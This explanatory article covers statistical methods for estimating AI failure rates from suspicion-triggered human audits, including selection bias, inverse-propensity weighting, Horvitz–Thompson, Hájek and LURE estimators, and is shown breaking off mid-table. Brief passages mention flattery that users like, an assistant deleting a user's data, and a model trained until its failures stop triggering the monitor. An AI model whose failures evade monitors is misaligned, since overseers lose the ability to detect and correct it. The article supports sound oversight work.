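# Estimating AI failure rates when human audits are triggered by suspicion: selection bias and inverse-propensity weighting

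## Triage rules, human audits and the failure rate to be estimated

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that break a stated standard. An output can be an answer, a whole conversation or an agent's run, which is the series of actions an AI system takes on its own to finish a task. Operators use the failure rate to decide whether a system is fit for its job and whether a new version is better than the old one. They can rarely measure it directly, because they have time to review only a small part of what the system produces, and they usually choose outputs that look suspicious rather than a random sample. The share of failures among the reviewed outputs is therefore not the system's failure rate. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of selection with inverse-propensity weighting, which gives a reviewed output more weight the smaller its chance of review was. Using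 this method requires care in defining the failure rate and in establishing how outputs were selected for review.

### Why people read only some outputs

OpenAI says it has more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Even far smaller services produce too many outputs for people to check them all. If a reviewer needs five minutes per output, 100,000 outputs take about 8,300 hours, a full week's work for more than 200 people. An agent's run that lasted hours will take much longer than five minutes to check.

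Call centres had this problem long before chatbots did. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, observe that a supervisor may get through a few dozen calls a day out of thousands, and a content moderation team a few hundred posts out of millions. They put example prices on the alternatives: one cent for a language model to score a text, twenty cents for a person to review it. At those prices 100,000 outputs cost $1,000 to score and $20,000 to review. (Twenty cents for five minutes is $2.40 an hour, so for anything that needs a careful reading the real gap is probably wider.)

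*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects common complaints from practitioners who monitor AI systems, drawing on the research literature and on workshops that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. Human review raises costs and struggles to keep up as a system gains users. Reliable verdicts on what a deployed system did often arrive late or not at all.

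### How a triage rule chooses

A triage rule chooses which outputs people read by deciding, before anyone has looked at an output, whether it seems suspicious. The crudest rule is a list of keywords. Others use a classifier, a program trained on past examples to sort texts into categories, or an automated judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output. User complaints also act as a triage rule, even when nobody planned them as one. Ao and colleagues call the general pattern "observe-then-escalate" and regard it as standard in service operations. Organisations can also combine several rules. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response in the company's internal monitoring, beginning with probes on a model's internal activations and ending with an automated investigation.

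One heuristic from OpenAI's alignment team finds failures without a list of failures to look for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for those in which the user's sentiment worsened. The judges then considered whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one of them, a user asked ambiguously for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT supplied code that removed entire rows, and the user lost everything. The fault would have been hard to see without the user's annoyed reply.

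Conversations in which the user's mood worsens are twice as likely as others to contain a failure, which helps auditors choose what to check. But the ratio does not determine either failure rate, since it fits 2% against 1% as well as 40% against 20%. Auditing only these conversations would also miss most failures unless worsening moods are common. If moods worsen in one conversation in ten, and these conversations fail at twice the rate of the others, they contain two failures for every nine elsewhere, or 18% of the total. Some of the faults that the judges found appeared to be imperceptible to users, which suggests that similar faults occur in conversations where the user's mood did not change.

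Other triage rules bias the sample in different ways. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from unhappy people. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure how much of what Pinterest's users see breaks its policies. They find that many harms go unreported, and that people who went looking for the offending material have no wish to report it. Across policies, the measured share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

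An automated judge's bias is harder to predict. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an earlier analysis of three judges that graded web agents. Of the runs that experts had marked as successes, the judges recognised 84% to 88% among the shortest third of runs but 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues point out that length need not be the cause. Still, a triage rule that flagged every run such a judge rejected would send more than half of the good long runs to human reviewers.

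### What counts as a failure, and out of what

An audit is a human review that ends in a verdict of failure or no failure. A failure is an output that a competent audit would judge to break the stated standard. An output that nobody reads can therefore be a failure, which is why the failure rate is hard to estimate. The standard needs a cut-off as well as a description. Sheahan asked the AI judges for a severity score from 0 to 7, and such scores give a failure rate only once someone has chosen the lowest score that counts as a failure.

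The failure rate can also depend on whether auditors count conversations or individual answers. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer to do more, until the user told it to stop. No single message was objectionable, so an auditor who counts answers may find no failures where one who counts conversations finds one.

The population is the full set of outputs that the rate describes, such as every conversation a service held in a given week. Dobi and colleagues include every item that at least one person saw on a chosen day. They count views rather than items because they want to know what users experienced. If a harmless post gets 10 views and a violating one gets 990, the violation rate is 50% of posts but 99% of views. Both figures are correct, so a failure rate is ambiguous unless its unit and population are stated.

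Most triage rules give each output a suspicion score and flag every output that scores above a threshold. The score is a guess about the verdict and cannot replace it. Pinterest's system uses a risk score to make some items more likely to be sampled, but it never uses the score as the label or excludes an item for scoring low.

The suspicion score affects the audits through the audit probability, also called the propensity, which is the chance that people audit a given output, given what the system had recorded about it beforehand. If software picks one in twenty flagged outputs at random, each flagged output has an audit probability of 0.05. If a reviewer instead opens whatever catches her eye in the queue, every output presumably has some audit probability, but nobody knows what it is. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026)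 starts from three records for each output: the information available before the audit, the known audit probability, and whether the audit took place. An organisation that keeps these records along with the verdicts can do the weighting later, which is usually impossible with the verdicts alone.

### Failure rate, precision and recall

The example from here on is an invented week in which an AI service produces 100,000 outputs. These outputs are the population. The service's triage rule flags 2,000 of them, of which 600 are failures. Of the 98,000 unflagged outputs, 490 are failures.

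| | Failures | Not failures | Total | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Unflagged | 490 | 97,510 | 98,000 | 0.5% |
| All outputs | 1,090 | 98,910 | 100,000 | 1.09% |

The auditor does not know most of this table. The system's logs give the total numbers of outputs and flags, but only an audit shows whether a particular output is a failure.

The system's failure rate is 1,090 out of 100,000, or 1.09%, and this is the figure a user or regulator would ask for. The 30% in the top row is the triage rule's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are failures. Precision matters for staffing the review team, because at 30%, seven in ten reviews of flagged outputs find no failure. Anyone who mistook precision for the failure rate would overstate the failure rate almost 28-fold. Recall is the share of all failures that the rule flags, here 600 out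 of 1,090, or 55%. It matters to a company that relies on the rule to catch failures before they do harm, because the rule in this example misses nearly half of them.

The three are tied together by simple arithmetic. Multiply the share of outputs that the rule flags by its precision, and the result is the share of all outputs that are both flagged and failures: 2% × 30% = 0.6%. Multiply the failure rate by the recall and the result is the same 0.6%. Hence

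$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.30}{0.5505} \approx 0.0109.$$

The logs give the flagged share without any audits, and audits of flagged outputs give the precision. Even auditing every flagged output would not give the recall, because its denominator includes the 490 failures that the rule missed.

Precision and recall depend on the triage rule as well as on the system. Suppose an engineer raises the threshold so that the rule flags only 500 outputs, 300 of them failures. Precision doubles to 60% and recall halves to about 28%, but the system fails as often as it did before. A manager who mistook precision for the failure rate would wrongly conclude that the system was failing twice as often.

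Precision also depends on how common failures are among the outputs being checked, so figures from test sets can be misleading. Sheahan tested AI judges on a set of outputs with deliberately more problem behaviour than real traffic. This is a sensible way to compare judges, because they would otherwise have few failures to find, but the resulting precision does not carry over to production. The triage rule in the example flags 55% of failures and 1.4% of other outputs. On a test set in which half the outputs were failures, the same rule would have a precision of 97%.

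### Estimates from a sample

Since nobody will audit all 100,000 outputs, any figure for the failure rate is an estimate, and a different sample of outputs could have given a different figure. A probability sample is drawn at random, and every member of the population has a known, nonzero probability of being selected. The expectation of an estimate is its average over all the samples the procedure could have drawn, weighted by their probabilities. An estimate is unbiased if its expectation equals the true value. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over those same possible samples, and it measures how far the estimate typically falls from its expectation.

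In the example, an auditor might pick 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs uniformly at random. Such a sample would contain 10.9 failures on average, so the expected value of the estimate is the true rate, 1.09%. The standard error is about $\sqrt{0.0109 \times 0.9891 / 1000}$, or 0.33 percentage points, so one sample could easily give 0.8% and the next 1.4%. The auditor would also find only about 11 failures. Auditing suspicious outputs is useful because 1,000 audits of flagged outputs would find about 300 failures, each of which an engineer could study and perhaps fix.

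## How suspicion-triggered audits distort the failure rate

Suspicion-triggered audits distort the failure rate by an amount that depends on how the team calculates the rate from them. Of the two obvious methods, one overstates the rate and the other understates it.

### Two opposite errors from the same audits

Suppose the team in the example audits only the 2,000 flagged outputs and finds 600 failures. Dividing by the number of audits gives the naive rate, 30%. Dividing by all 100,000 outputs gives 0.6%, but this counts the 98,000 unflagged outputs as successes. The true rate, 1.09%, lies between the two.

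The 98,000 outputs that nobody read contain 490 failures. Dividing the failures found by the number of audits assumes that these outputs fail as often as the flagged ones, which would mean 29,400 failures among them. Dividing by the total number of outputs instead assumes that the unread ones contain no failures.

The colleague's guess, the second one, is closer here, but how close depends on the triage rule's recall, which these audits do not measure. The rule catches 55% of failures, so the guess is 55% of the true failure rate. With a recall of 10%, it would be a tenth of the true rate. As long as the auditors' verdicts are right, the guess is a lower bound. The two guesses differ by a factor of 50 because the rule flags one output in 50. A company under scrutiny has an obvious reason to prefer the lower one, and a firm that sells monitoring tools has an equally obvious reason to prefer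 the higher.

### A formula for the error

Many organisations also audit some unflagged outputs. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a typical example, a production system that sorts content by quality. Reviewers usually label the items that the system escalates, but audits cover only some of the items it passes automatically, and many of those never get a label.

Suppose, then, that the team audits a random half of the flagged outputs and a random 1% of the unflagged ones. That makes 1,000 audits with about 300 failures and 980 audits with about 5. Pooled, they give 304.9 expected failures in 1,980 audits, or 15.4%. Nearly half of the audits now come from the unflagged outputs, and the naive rate is still 14 times the true one. (Pooling flatters the triage rule too: 300 of the 305 failures found were flagged, so its recall appears to be 98%.)

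A short derivation shows where the 15.4% comes from. For each output, let $Y$ be 1 if it is a failure and 0 if not, let $A$ be 1 if someone audits it and 0 if not, and let $p$ be its audit probability. The naive rate is the sum of $AY$ divided by the sum of $A$. Over a large number of outputs, this ratio settles at $E[AY]/E[A]$, where $E$ stands for the average over the population. If the audit decision depends only on what the system recorded beforehand and on chance, then an output with audit probability $p$ gets an audit with that probability whether or not it is a failure. So $p$ can replace $A$ in both averages:

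$$\text{naive rate} \;\to\; \frac{E[pY]}{E[p]}.$$

The covariance of $p$ and $Y$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, $\mathrm{Cov}(p,Y) = E[pY] - E[p]\,E[Y]$. It is positive when outputs with a high audit probability tend to be failures. Since $E[Y]$ is the failure rate, rearranging gives

$$\frac{E[pY]}{E[p]} = \text{failure rate} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,Y)}{E[p]}.$$

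The last term is the bias. In the example, $E[p]$ is 1,980/100,000 = 0.0198 and $E[pY]$ is 304.9/100,000 = 0.003049, so the covariance is 0.003049 − 0.0198 × 0.0109 ≈ 0.00283. Dividing by 0.0198 gives a bias of 14.3 percentage points. Adding this to the true failure rate of 1.09% gives the 15.4% failure rate expected among audited cases.

When there are only two audit probabilities, one for flagged and one for unflagged outputs, the covariance breaks up further:

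$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,Y) = f(1-f)\,(p_1-p_0)\,(r_1-r_0).$$

Here $f$ is the flagged share, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the audit probabilities of flagged and unflagged outputs, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are their failure rates. The bias vanishes if the team audits both groups at the same rate, or if both groups fail at the same rate. In the second case, though, flagging wouldn't help find failures, so the team would have no reason to keep the flagging rule.

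The better a triage rule is at flagging failures, the more the naive rate overstates the true failure rate. With audit probabilities still at 50% and 1%, a rule that flagged outputs at random would give a naive rate that settles at the true 1.09%. A perfect rule would flag all 1,090 failures and nothing else. The team would then audit 545 flagged outputs and about 989 unflagged ones, and because only the flagged outputs are failures, the naive rate would be 35.5%. If the team audited only what this rule flagged, the naive rate would be 100%.

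A bigger audit budget doesn't help either if the team spends it in the same proportions. Doubling every audit probability doubles both the covariance and $E[p]$, so their ratio doesn't change. Auditing all the flagged outputs and 2% of the unflagged ones again gives 15.4%. More audits do shrink the apparent uncertainty, though. Someone who treated the 1,980 audits as a random sample would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 13.8% to 17.0%. With ten times as many outputs and audits, the interval would narrow to about 14.9% to 15.9%, still far above 1.09%.

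Extra audits reduce the bias if they go to unflagged outputs, because this narrows the gap between the two audit probabilities. But auditing every flagged output and 10% of the rest takes 11,800 audits, and the naive rate is still 5.5%. The plain random sample of 1,000 from the previous section would give a far more accurate estimate with far fewer audits.

The covariance can also be negative, which makes the naive rate too low. This happens when audits go mainly to outputs that fail less often than the rest. Audits triggered by user complaints could have this effect if users like the fault, as with flattery, or never notice it. Reviewers would then spend their time on complaints about refusals that were often justified, while the faulty answers went unreviewed.

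### False trends and false comparisons

Changes in the naive rate are no more reliable than its level. When the team audits everything the rule flags, the naive rate is the rule's precision, which rises with a stricter threshold. If the stricter threshold flags 1,000 outputs and 450 are failures, the naive rate rises from 30% to 45%, while the share of all outputs that auditors found to be failures drops from 0.6% to 0.45%. The system would appear to get worse by half on the first measure and better by a quarter on the second, although only the threshold changed.

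Thresholds change for many reasons unrelated to the system under review. A cut in the review budget has the same effect as a higher threshold if reviewers start with the most suspicious outputs and stop when time runs out. Retraining the classifier that produces the suspicion score also changes which outputs people read.

Suspicion-triggered audits distort comparisons between model versions most, because teams often change the monitoring when they release a new version. Version A is the system in the example, audited with the original threshold. Version B has a fifth fewer failures than A at every level of suspicion, and the outputs it gets right where A would have failed no longer look suspicious. The team audits B with the stricter threshold. Version C fails as often as A and is audited with the original threshold, but half of the failures that the rule used to flag no longer look suspicious.

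| | Failures per 100,000 outputs | Flagged and audited | Failures found | Naive rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1,090 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 1.09% |
| Version B | 872 | 910 | 360 | 40% | 0.87% |
| Version C | 1,090 | 1,700 | 300 | 18% | 1.09% |

The naive rate makes the best of the three look the worst. Keeping the threshold fixed would have prevented the mistake about B, but it doesn't help with C, where the relation between suspicion and failure has changed. C is more worrying because an engineer could easily produce a case like it by training a model until it stopped triggering the classifier. The naive rate would then improve only because failures had become harder to detect.

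Two versions come out in the right order only if the difference between their biases is too small to cancel the true difference in their failure rates. At failure rates near 1%, true differences are usually fractions of a percentage point, while the biases in the table range from 17 to 39 points.

Ao and colleagues prove that a comparison of this kind can be wrong no matter how many audits the organisation pays for. In their setup, a manager chooses between configurations of a service, such as two chatbots. An automated judge gives every conversation a score $F$ between 0 and 1. A human audit gives the true quality $Y$, also between 0 and 1, where higher is better here. The chance of an audit may depend on the conversation and on the judge's score.

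The second part of their Theorem 3.5 concerns a manager who estimates the quality of at least one configuration with an unweighted average of audited outcomes. It assumes that conversations are independent draws from one distribution and that both scores stay between 0 and 1. It does not otherwise restrict how the judge's scores relate to true quality, and the relation may differ between configurations. Under these assumptions, there is some case, and some audit policy based on the judge's score, in which the average converges to the wrong value as the number of audits grows, and the probability of choosing the wrong configuration does not shrink to zero. In their November 2026 revision, Ao and colleagues give this wrong value as the $E[pY]/E[p]$ derived above, with $\pi$ in place of $p$.

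The theorem shows that a suspicion-based policy can pick the wrong chatbot, not that every such policy does. But the audit policy in the proof is an ordinary one. The manager audits every conversation that scores above 0.5 and a small random share of the others. Suppose that share is 10%, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each chatbot has 1,000 conversations.

For chatbot 1, the judge is right, so $Y = F$. The judge is badly wrong for chatbot 2, where conversations that score above 0.5 have quality $1 - F$ and all those that score lower are perfect.

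| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the 500 high-scoring conversations (500 audits) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average quality of the 500 low-scoring conversations (50 audits) | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| True average quality | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Unweighted average over 550 audits | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Chatbot 2 is better, but the unweighted averages put it far behind. This happened even though every conversation had at least a 10% chance of an audit, so setting a minimum chance doesn't fix the averages by itself. They rank the two chatbots in the wrong order until the manager audits two thirds of the low-scoring conversations.

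Real judges are presumably less perverse than the one for chatbot 2, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever a judge treats two systems differently. For example, the judges of web agents in the previous section recognised a much smaller share of the successes among long runs than among short ones, so using them to compare a system that takes long runs with one that takes short runs would be risky.

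### Measured errors in machine-learning tests

Machine-learning researchers found the same bias when they tried to use fewer labels. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, studied a training method in which software picks the examples that people label. They proved that a model's average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) on the picked examples is generally a biased estimate of its average loss on the population. In their experiments with fixed models, the unweighted average was too high because the software had picked the hardest examples.

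Researchers had mostly ignored the problem. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers on active learning for images with neural networks that built on an influential 2017 method. Two mentioned the bias, and neither dealt with it. Ignoring it did less harm than one might expect because the bias can partly offset a neural network's tendency to fit its training examples too closely, but there is no such benefit when the aim is to measure how good a finished model is.

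Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, applied the idea to measurement. They trained a neural network on 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and set aside 10,000 others as a test set. The network was Bayesian, a type designed to estimate its own uncertainty well, and it classified about 88% to 92% of validation images correctly. Software then chose 1,000 test images for labelling, using the network's predictive entropy as a suspicion score. Predictive entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several answers, and an image's chance of selection was proportional to it.

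Because all 10,000 labels existed, Kossen and colleagues could compare each estimate with the true average loss. They repeated the procedure hundreds of times (692 runs according to a caption, 962 according to the appendix). They report that the unweighted estimates "clearly overestimate model error", but show the size of the overestimate only as a curve. LURE, a weighted estimator that Farquhar and colleagues had introduced, removed the bias.

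Farquhar and colleagues had found only a small bias on Fashion-MNIST. They picked the images using a different score, based on how much plausible versions of the network disagree. This may explain the difference, since a score that tracks the loss less closely has a smaller covariance with it. Kossen and colleagues also expected the bias to be larger for overconfident models, which would make the unweighted average a bad basis for choosing between models.

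These experiments used milder selection than most triage rules do. Kossen and colleagues gave every image at least a fifth of the selection probability it would have had under uniform sampling. In the example, by contrast, a flagged output is 50 times as likely to be audited as an unflagged one.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) apply active testing to language models. The first also restates the 2021 result about the unweighted average.

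*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measures how a model's faithfulness score changes when evaluators look only at problems it answered correctly. Faithfulness here means roughly whether the model's written reasoning determines its answer. The score was 0.507 over all problems and about 0.58 over the correctly answered ones. Problems with more steps were less likely to be answered correctly, so the selection favoured short ones. The selection was fairly gentle, since no selected problem had an estimated selection probability below 26%, but it still raised the score by about 7 points. The problems were selected for correctness rather than suspicion, but the arithmetic of the bias is the same.

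### Alert counts from OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the system had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The alerts went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams for review. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity.

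Estimating a failure rate from these counts requires the monitor's precision and recall, which the counts don't include. The counts give only the share of runs flagged, and an alert is only a suspicion until a reviewer reaches a verdict. "Tens of millions" means at least 10 million runs, so the flagged share is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, or 0.01%. Even this ratio is rough, because the alerts are counted in conversations and the total in runs.

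Even if every alert was a real failure, the 1,000 alerts are consistent with very different failure rates. The rate would be about 0.02% if the monitor caught half of all failures of that severity, but about 1% if it caught one in a hundred. Similarly, the absence of alerts at the highest severity does not show that no such failures occurred, because a monitor that could not detect them would also have raised no alerts.

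The red-team conversations also distort the failure rate of ordinary work because they belong to a different population. Estimating that rate requires removing them from both the alerts and the total. Otherwise, more red-teaming in a given month would look like a rise in the agents' failure rate.

The counts give an estimated workload of six or seven moderate alerts a day for the reviewers. Combined with the reviewers' verdicts, they would also give a lower bound on the failure rate, calculated by dividing confirmed failures in ordinary work by all ordinary runs. Estimating the rate itself requires human verdicts on some of the runs that triggered no alert, and a record of how likely each run was to be chosen for review.

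## Weighting each audit by the inverse of its probability

The naive rate in the example is 15.4%, against a true rate of 1.09%, because the team is 50 times as likely to audit a flagged output as an unflagged one. Weighting corrects for this by counting each audited output once for every output it represents. The team reads one in 100 unflagged outputs, so each one it reads represents 100, including itself. It reads half of the flagged outputs, so each of those represents two.

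### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, derived the standard estimator for samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. For a failure rate it is

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i Y_i}{p_i}.$$

$N$ is the number of outputs in the population, and $A$, $Y$ and $p$ mean the same as before, now indexed by output. An unaudited output adds nothing to the sum, so we don't need to know whether it was a failure.

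The proof that the estimator is unbiased takes three lines. Treat the verdicts $Y_i$ as fixed facts, including the ones that nobody will ever learn. Only the choice of audits is random, and the average of $A_i$ over all the samples the team could have drawn is $p_i$. Hence

$$\begin{aligned}
E[\hat\theta_{\mathrm{HT}}] &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E[A_i]\,Y_i}{p_i}\\
&= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i\,Y_i}{p_i}\\
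&= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i ,
\end{aligned}$$

and the last line is the failure rate. The naive rate went wrong because it averaged $pY$ where it should have averaged $Y$, and dividing by $p$ removes the extra factor.

The proof requires only that every $p_i$ is correct and greater than zero, though this is harder to guarantee than it sounds. The triage rule can be useless, the failures can cluster in any pattern, and the audits can depend on one another.

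Suppose the audits in the example find 300 failures among the flagged outputs and 5 among the unflagged ones. The weighted count is 300 × 2 + 5 × 100 = 1,100 failures, or 1.10% of 100,000 outputs. The true rate is 1.09%. The two differ slightly because the expected number of failures in the 980 unflagged audits is 4.9, and an actual count must be a whole number. Each failure found among unflagged outputs moves the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, so finding four or six would have given 1.0% or 1.2%. One more failure among the flagged outputs would have moved it by only 0.002 points.

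Weighting also fixes the comparison of the two chatbots in the previous section. Each high-scoring conversation counts once, because the manager read them all, and each audited low-scoring one counts ten times, because the manager read one in ten. The estimated failure rate is then (500 × 0.75 + 50 × 10 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 0.50 for chatbot 1 and (500 × 0.25 + 50 × 10 × 1.00) / 1,000 = 0.625 for chatbot 2, and both estimates match the true rates.

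### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A variant named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek has the same numerator, but divides by the sum of the weights of the audited outputs instead of by $N$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{Hájek}} = \frac{\sum_i A_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_i A_i/p_i}.$$

The denominator is itself an estimate of $N$. The system's logs give $N$ exactly, but dividing by the estimate often makes the result more stable, because a sample that inflates the numerator tends to inflate the denominator too. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, illustrate this with ten items that all have the value 1. One is selected with probability 1 in 100,000, and the other nine with probability one half. If the sample contains four of the nine, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average is 0.8. If it also contains the rare item, the estimate rises to about 10,000. The Hájek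 estimate is exactly 1 in both cases.

Something similar but much milder can happen in the example if the software decides separately whether to audit each output, so that the number of audits varies. Suppose it picks 1,000 flagged outputs and 1,010 unflagged ones, 30 more unflagged outputs than expected, and the reviewers again find 300 and 5 failures. The weights now add up to 103,000.

| | Weighted count | Horvitz–Thompson (divide by 100,000) | Hájek (divide by 103,000) |
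|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,100 | 1.10% | 1.07% |
| Not failures | 101,900 | 101.90% | 98.93% |
| Total | 103,000 | 103.00% | 100.00% |

A success rate of 101.9% is absurd, but an unbiased estimator can produce one, since all that unbiasedness promises is that the errors cancel on average over many samples. For the failure rate, the choice hardly matters. Khan and Ugander derive the variance of both estimators for large populations and independent draws. It is $1/N$ times the population average of

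$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,(Y-\lambda\mu)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the true rate, $\lambda$ is 0 for Horvitz–Thompson and $\lambda$ is 1 for Hájek. With the example's numbers, the average is 0.4911 for Horvitz–Thompson and 0.4919 for Hájek, a difference of 0.2%. For the success rate, by contrast, the Horvitz–Thompson standard error is 14 times the Hájek one. Almost every output is a success, so each surplus audit of an unflagged output adds 100 to the count of successes, whereas it usually adds nothing to the count of failures.

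Other values of $\lambda$ are possible, and Khan and Ugander propose estimating the best one from the data. In the example, the best value would be about 0.46, roughly halfway between the two standard estimators, and using it would reduce the variance by half a percent. That reduction hardly justifies the extra estimation here, but it could be larger for more common outcomes.

*Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) collects rules of thumb from the survey literature. Horvitz–Thompson tends to do better when the outcome is proportional to the selection probability. Hájek tends to do better when the outcome is nearly constant, or is weakly or negatively correlated with the selection probability. If the triage rule works, audits are more likely where failures are more common, which favours Horvitz–Thompson. If the rule is poor, or if auditors are measuring something common such as average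 quality, Hájek is the safer choice. Hájek also works without knowing $N$, while Horvitz–Thompson does not. A team that wants the failure rate of conversations about medicine may not know $N$, because it may learn only from the audit itself whether a conversation was about medicine.

This ratio estimate is slightly biased because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. According to *Worth Weighting?* (2017), the bias shrinks in proportion as the expected sample size grows, but it can be large if the units with the smallest selection probabilities tend to have extreme values. In the example, the bias is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), which corrects a different statistic with an audit sample, accepts this bias in its experiments because small audit probabilities produce large weights.

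### Where the audit probabilities come from

Software can decide independently whether to audit each output. It generates a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the output to a reviewer if the number is below $p$. This works while outputs are still arriving, and $p$ can rise smoothly with the suspicion score instead of jumping at a threshold. The drawback is that the number of audits is unpredictable. In the example, it has an expected value of 1,980 and a standard deviation of 38.

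More than one audit program can select the same output. Suppose one program picks half of the flagged outputs and another picks 1% of all outputs, regardless of flags. A flagged output is missed by both with probability 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so its audit probability is 0.505 and its weight is 1.98. Using a weight of 2 would make little difference here. But if a third program picked 10% of all outputs from new customers, the unflagged outputs in that group would have an audit probability of about 0.11 and a weight of about 9, so a weight of 100 would be badly wrong.

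Stratified sampling fixes the workload. The team sorts the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each. In a stratum of $N_h$ outputs from which the team draws $n_h$, every output has the audit probability $n_h/N_h$. Drawing 1,000 of the 2,000 flagged outputs and 980 of the 98,000 unflagged ones gives the familiar 0.5 and 0.01. The weights now add up to exactly 100,000, so the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates are identical. Both equal the failure rate found in each stratum, averaged in proportion to the strata's sizes:

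$$0.02\times\frac{300}{1{,}000} + 0.98\times\frac{5}{980} = 0.011.$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which applies stratified sampling to human audits of AI output, notes that this average is unbiased if each stratum has a fixed number of audits, drawn by simple random sampling. Stratified sampling is older than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Survey Statistician (2023) credits a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman with showing its benefits over the then popular practice of assembling a miniature copy of the population. It is probably the easiest design to run and explain for a team that audits in weekly batches. However, it requires a complete list of outputs before the draw, which isn't needed when the decision to audit is made independently for each output.

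### Drawing outputs one at a time

Sometimes a team wants to use each verdict to help choose the next output to audit. If a reviewer finds that an agent deleted the wrong files, the software might raise the suspicion scores of similar runs before drawing again from the remaining outputs. The overall chance that a given output is audited is then very hard to calculate, because it depends on the verdicts reviewers would have reached in other possible sequences of draws. But the chance of picking each remaining output at each draw is known, because the software sets it. Let $q_m$ be this chance for the output picked at draw $m$.

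Farquhar and colleagues point out that weighting that output by $1/(Nq_m)$ and averaging over the draws gives a biased estimate. The second draw cannot pick the output that the first draw removed, so its weighted verdict represents only the outputs that remain. Later terms therefore omit failures already found, which makes the average too low. To correct this, they first add the number of failures found in earlier draws, divided by $N$, to each draw's weighted verdict. Each resulting term is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and so is the plain average of all the terms.

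The plain average has an odd property, though. Even when every draw is uniform, it gives earlier draws more weight than later ones. With 1,980 draws from 100,000 outputs, the first would count about 2% more than normal and the last about 2% less, for no good reason. LURE, which stands for "levelled unbiased risk estimator", combines the terms in different proportions to remove this imbalance. For $M$ audits it is

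$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m Y_m,\qquad
v_m = 1+s_m\,(r_m-1),$$

where $Y_m$ is the verdict on the output picked at draw $m$, $r_m$ compares that output's chance of selection with a uniform draw, and $s_m$ is a scaling factor.

The weight $v_m$ starts from 1, its value in an ordinary average. At draw $m$ there are $N-m+1$ outputs left, so a uniform draw would give each a chance of $1/(N-m+1)$. The ratio $r_m$ is this uniform chance divided by the actual chance $q_m$, so it is below 1 if the output was more likely to be drawn than under a uniform draw, and above 1 if it was less likely. Subtracting 1 from $r_m$ gives the correction, which is zero if the draw was uniform.

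The factor $s_m = (N-M)/(N-m)$ scales the correction. It rises from its smallest value at the first draw to 1 at the last, which compensates for the extra influence that early draws would otherwise have. It also shrinks as the audits cover more of the population. If the team audits everything, all the weights equal 1, as they should, since a complete count needs no correction. The expected value of each $v_m$ is 1, whatever the draws.

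Suppose the software in the example is 50 times as likely to draw each flagged output as each unflagged one. At the first of 1,980 draws, $q$ is 50/198,000 for a flagged output and 1/198,000 for an unflagged one. The LURE weights are then 0.059 and 1.96. These are much smaller than 2 and 100 because LURE divides by the number of audits rather than the number of outputs.

A population of three outputs is small enough to check by hand. A and B are failures and C is not, so the failure rate is 2/3. The software draws two of the three, one at a time, and until A is drawn it is twice as likely to be picked as each other remaining output. There are six possible ordered pairs.

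| Order | Probability | Unweighted | Weighted by $1/(Nq_m)$ | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/4 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| A, C | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| B, A | 1/6 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.958 |
| B, C | 1/12 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
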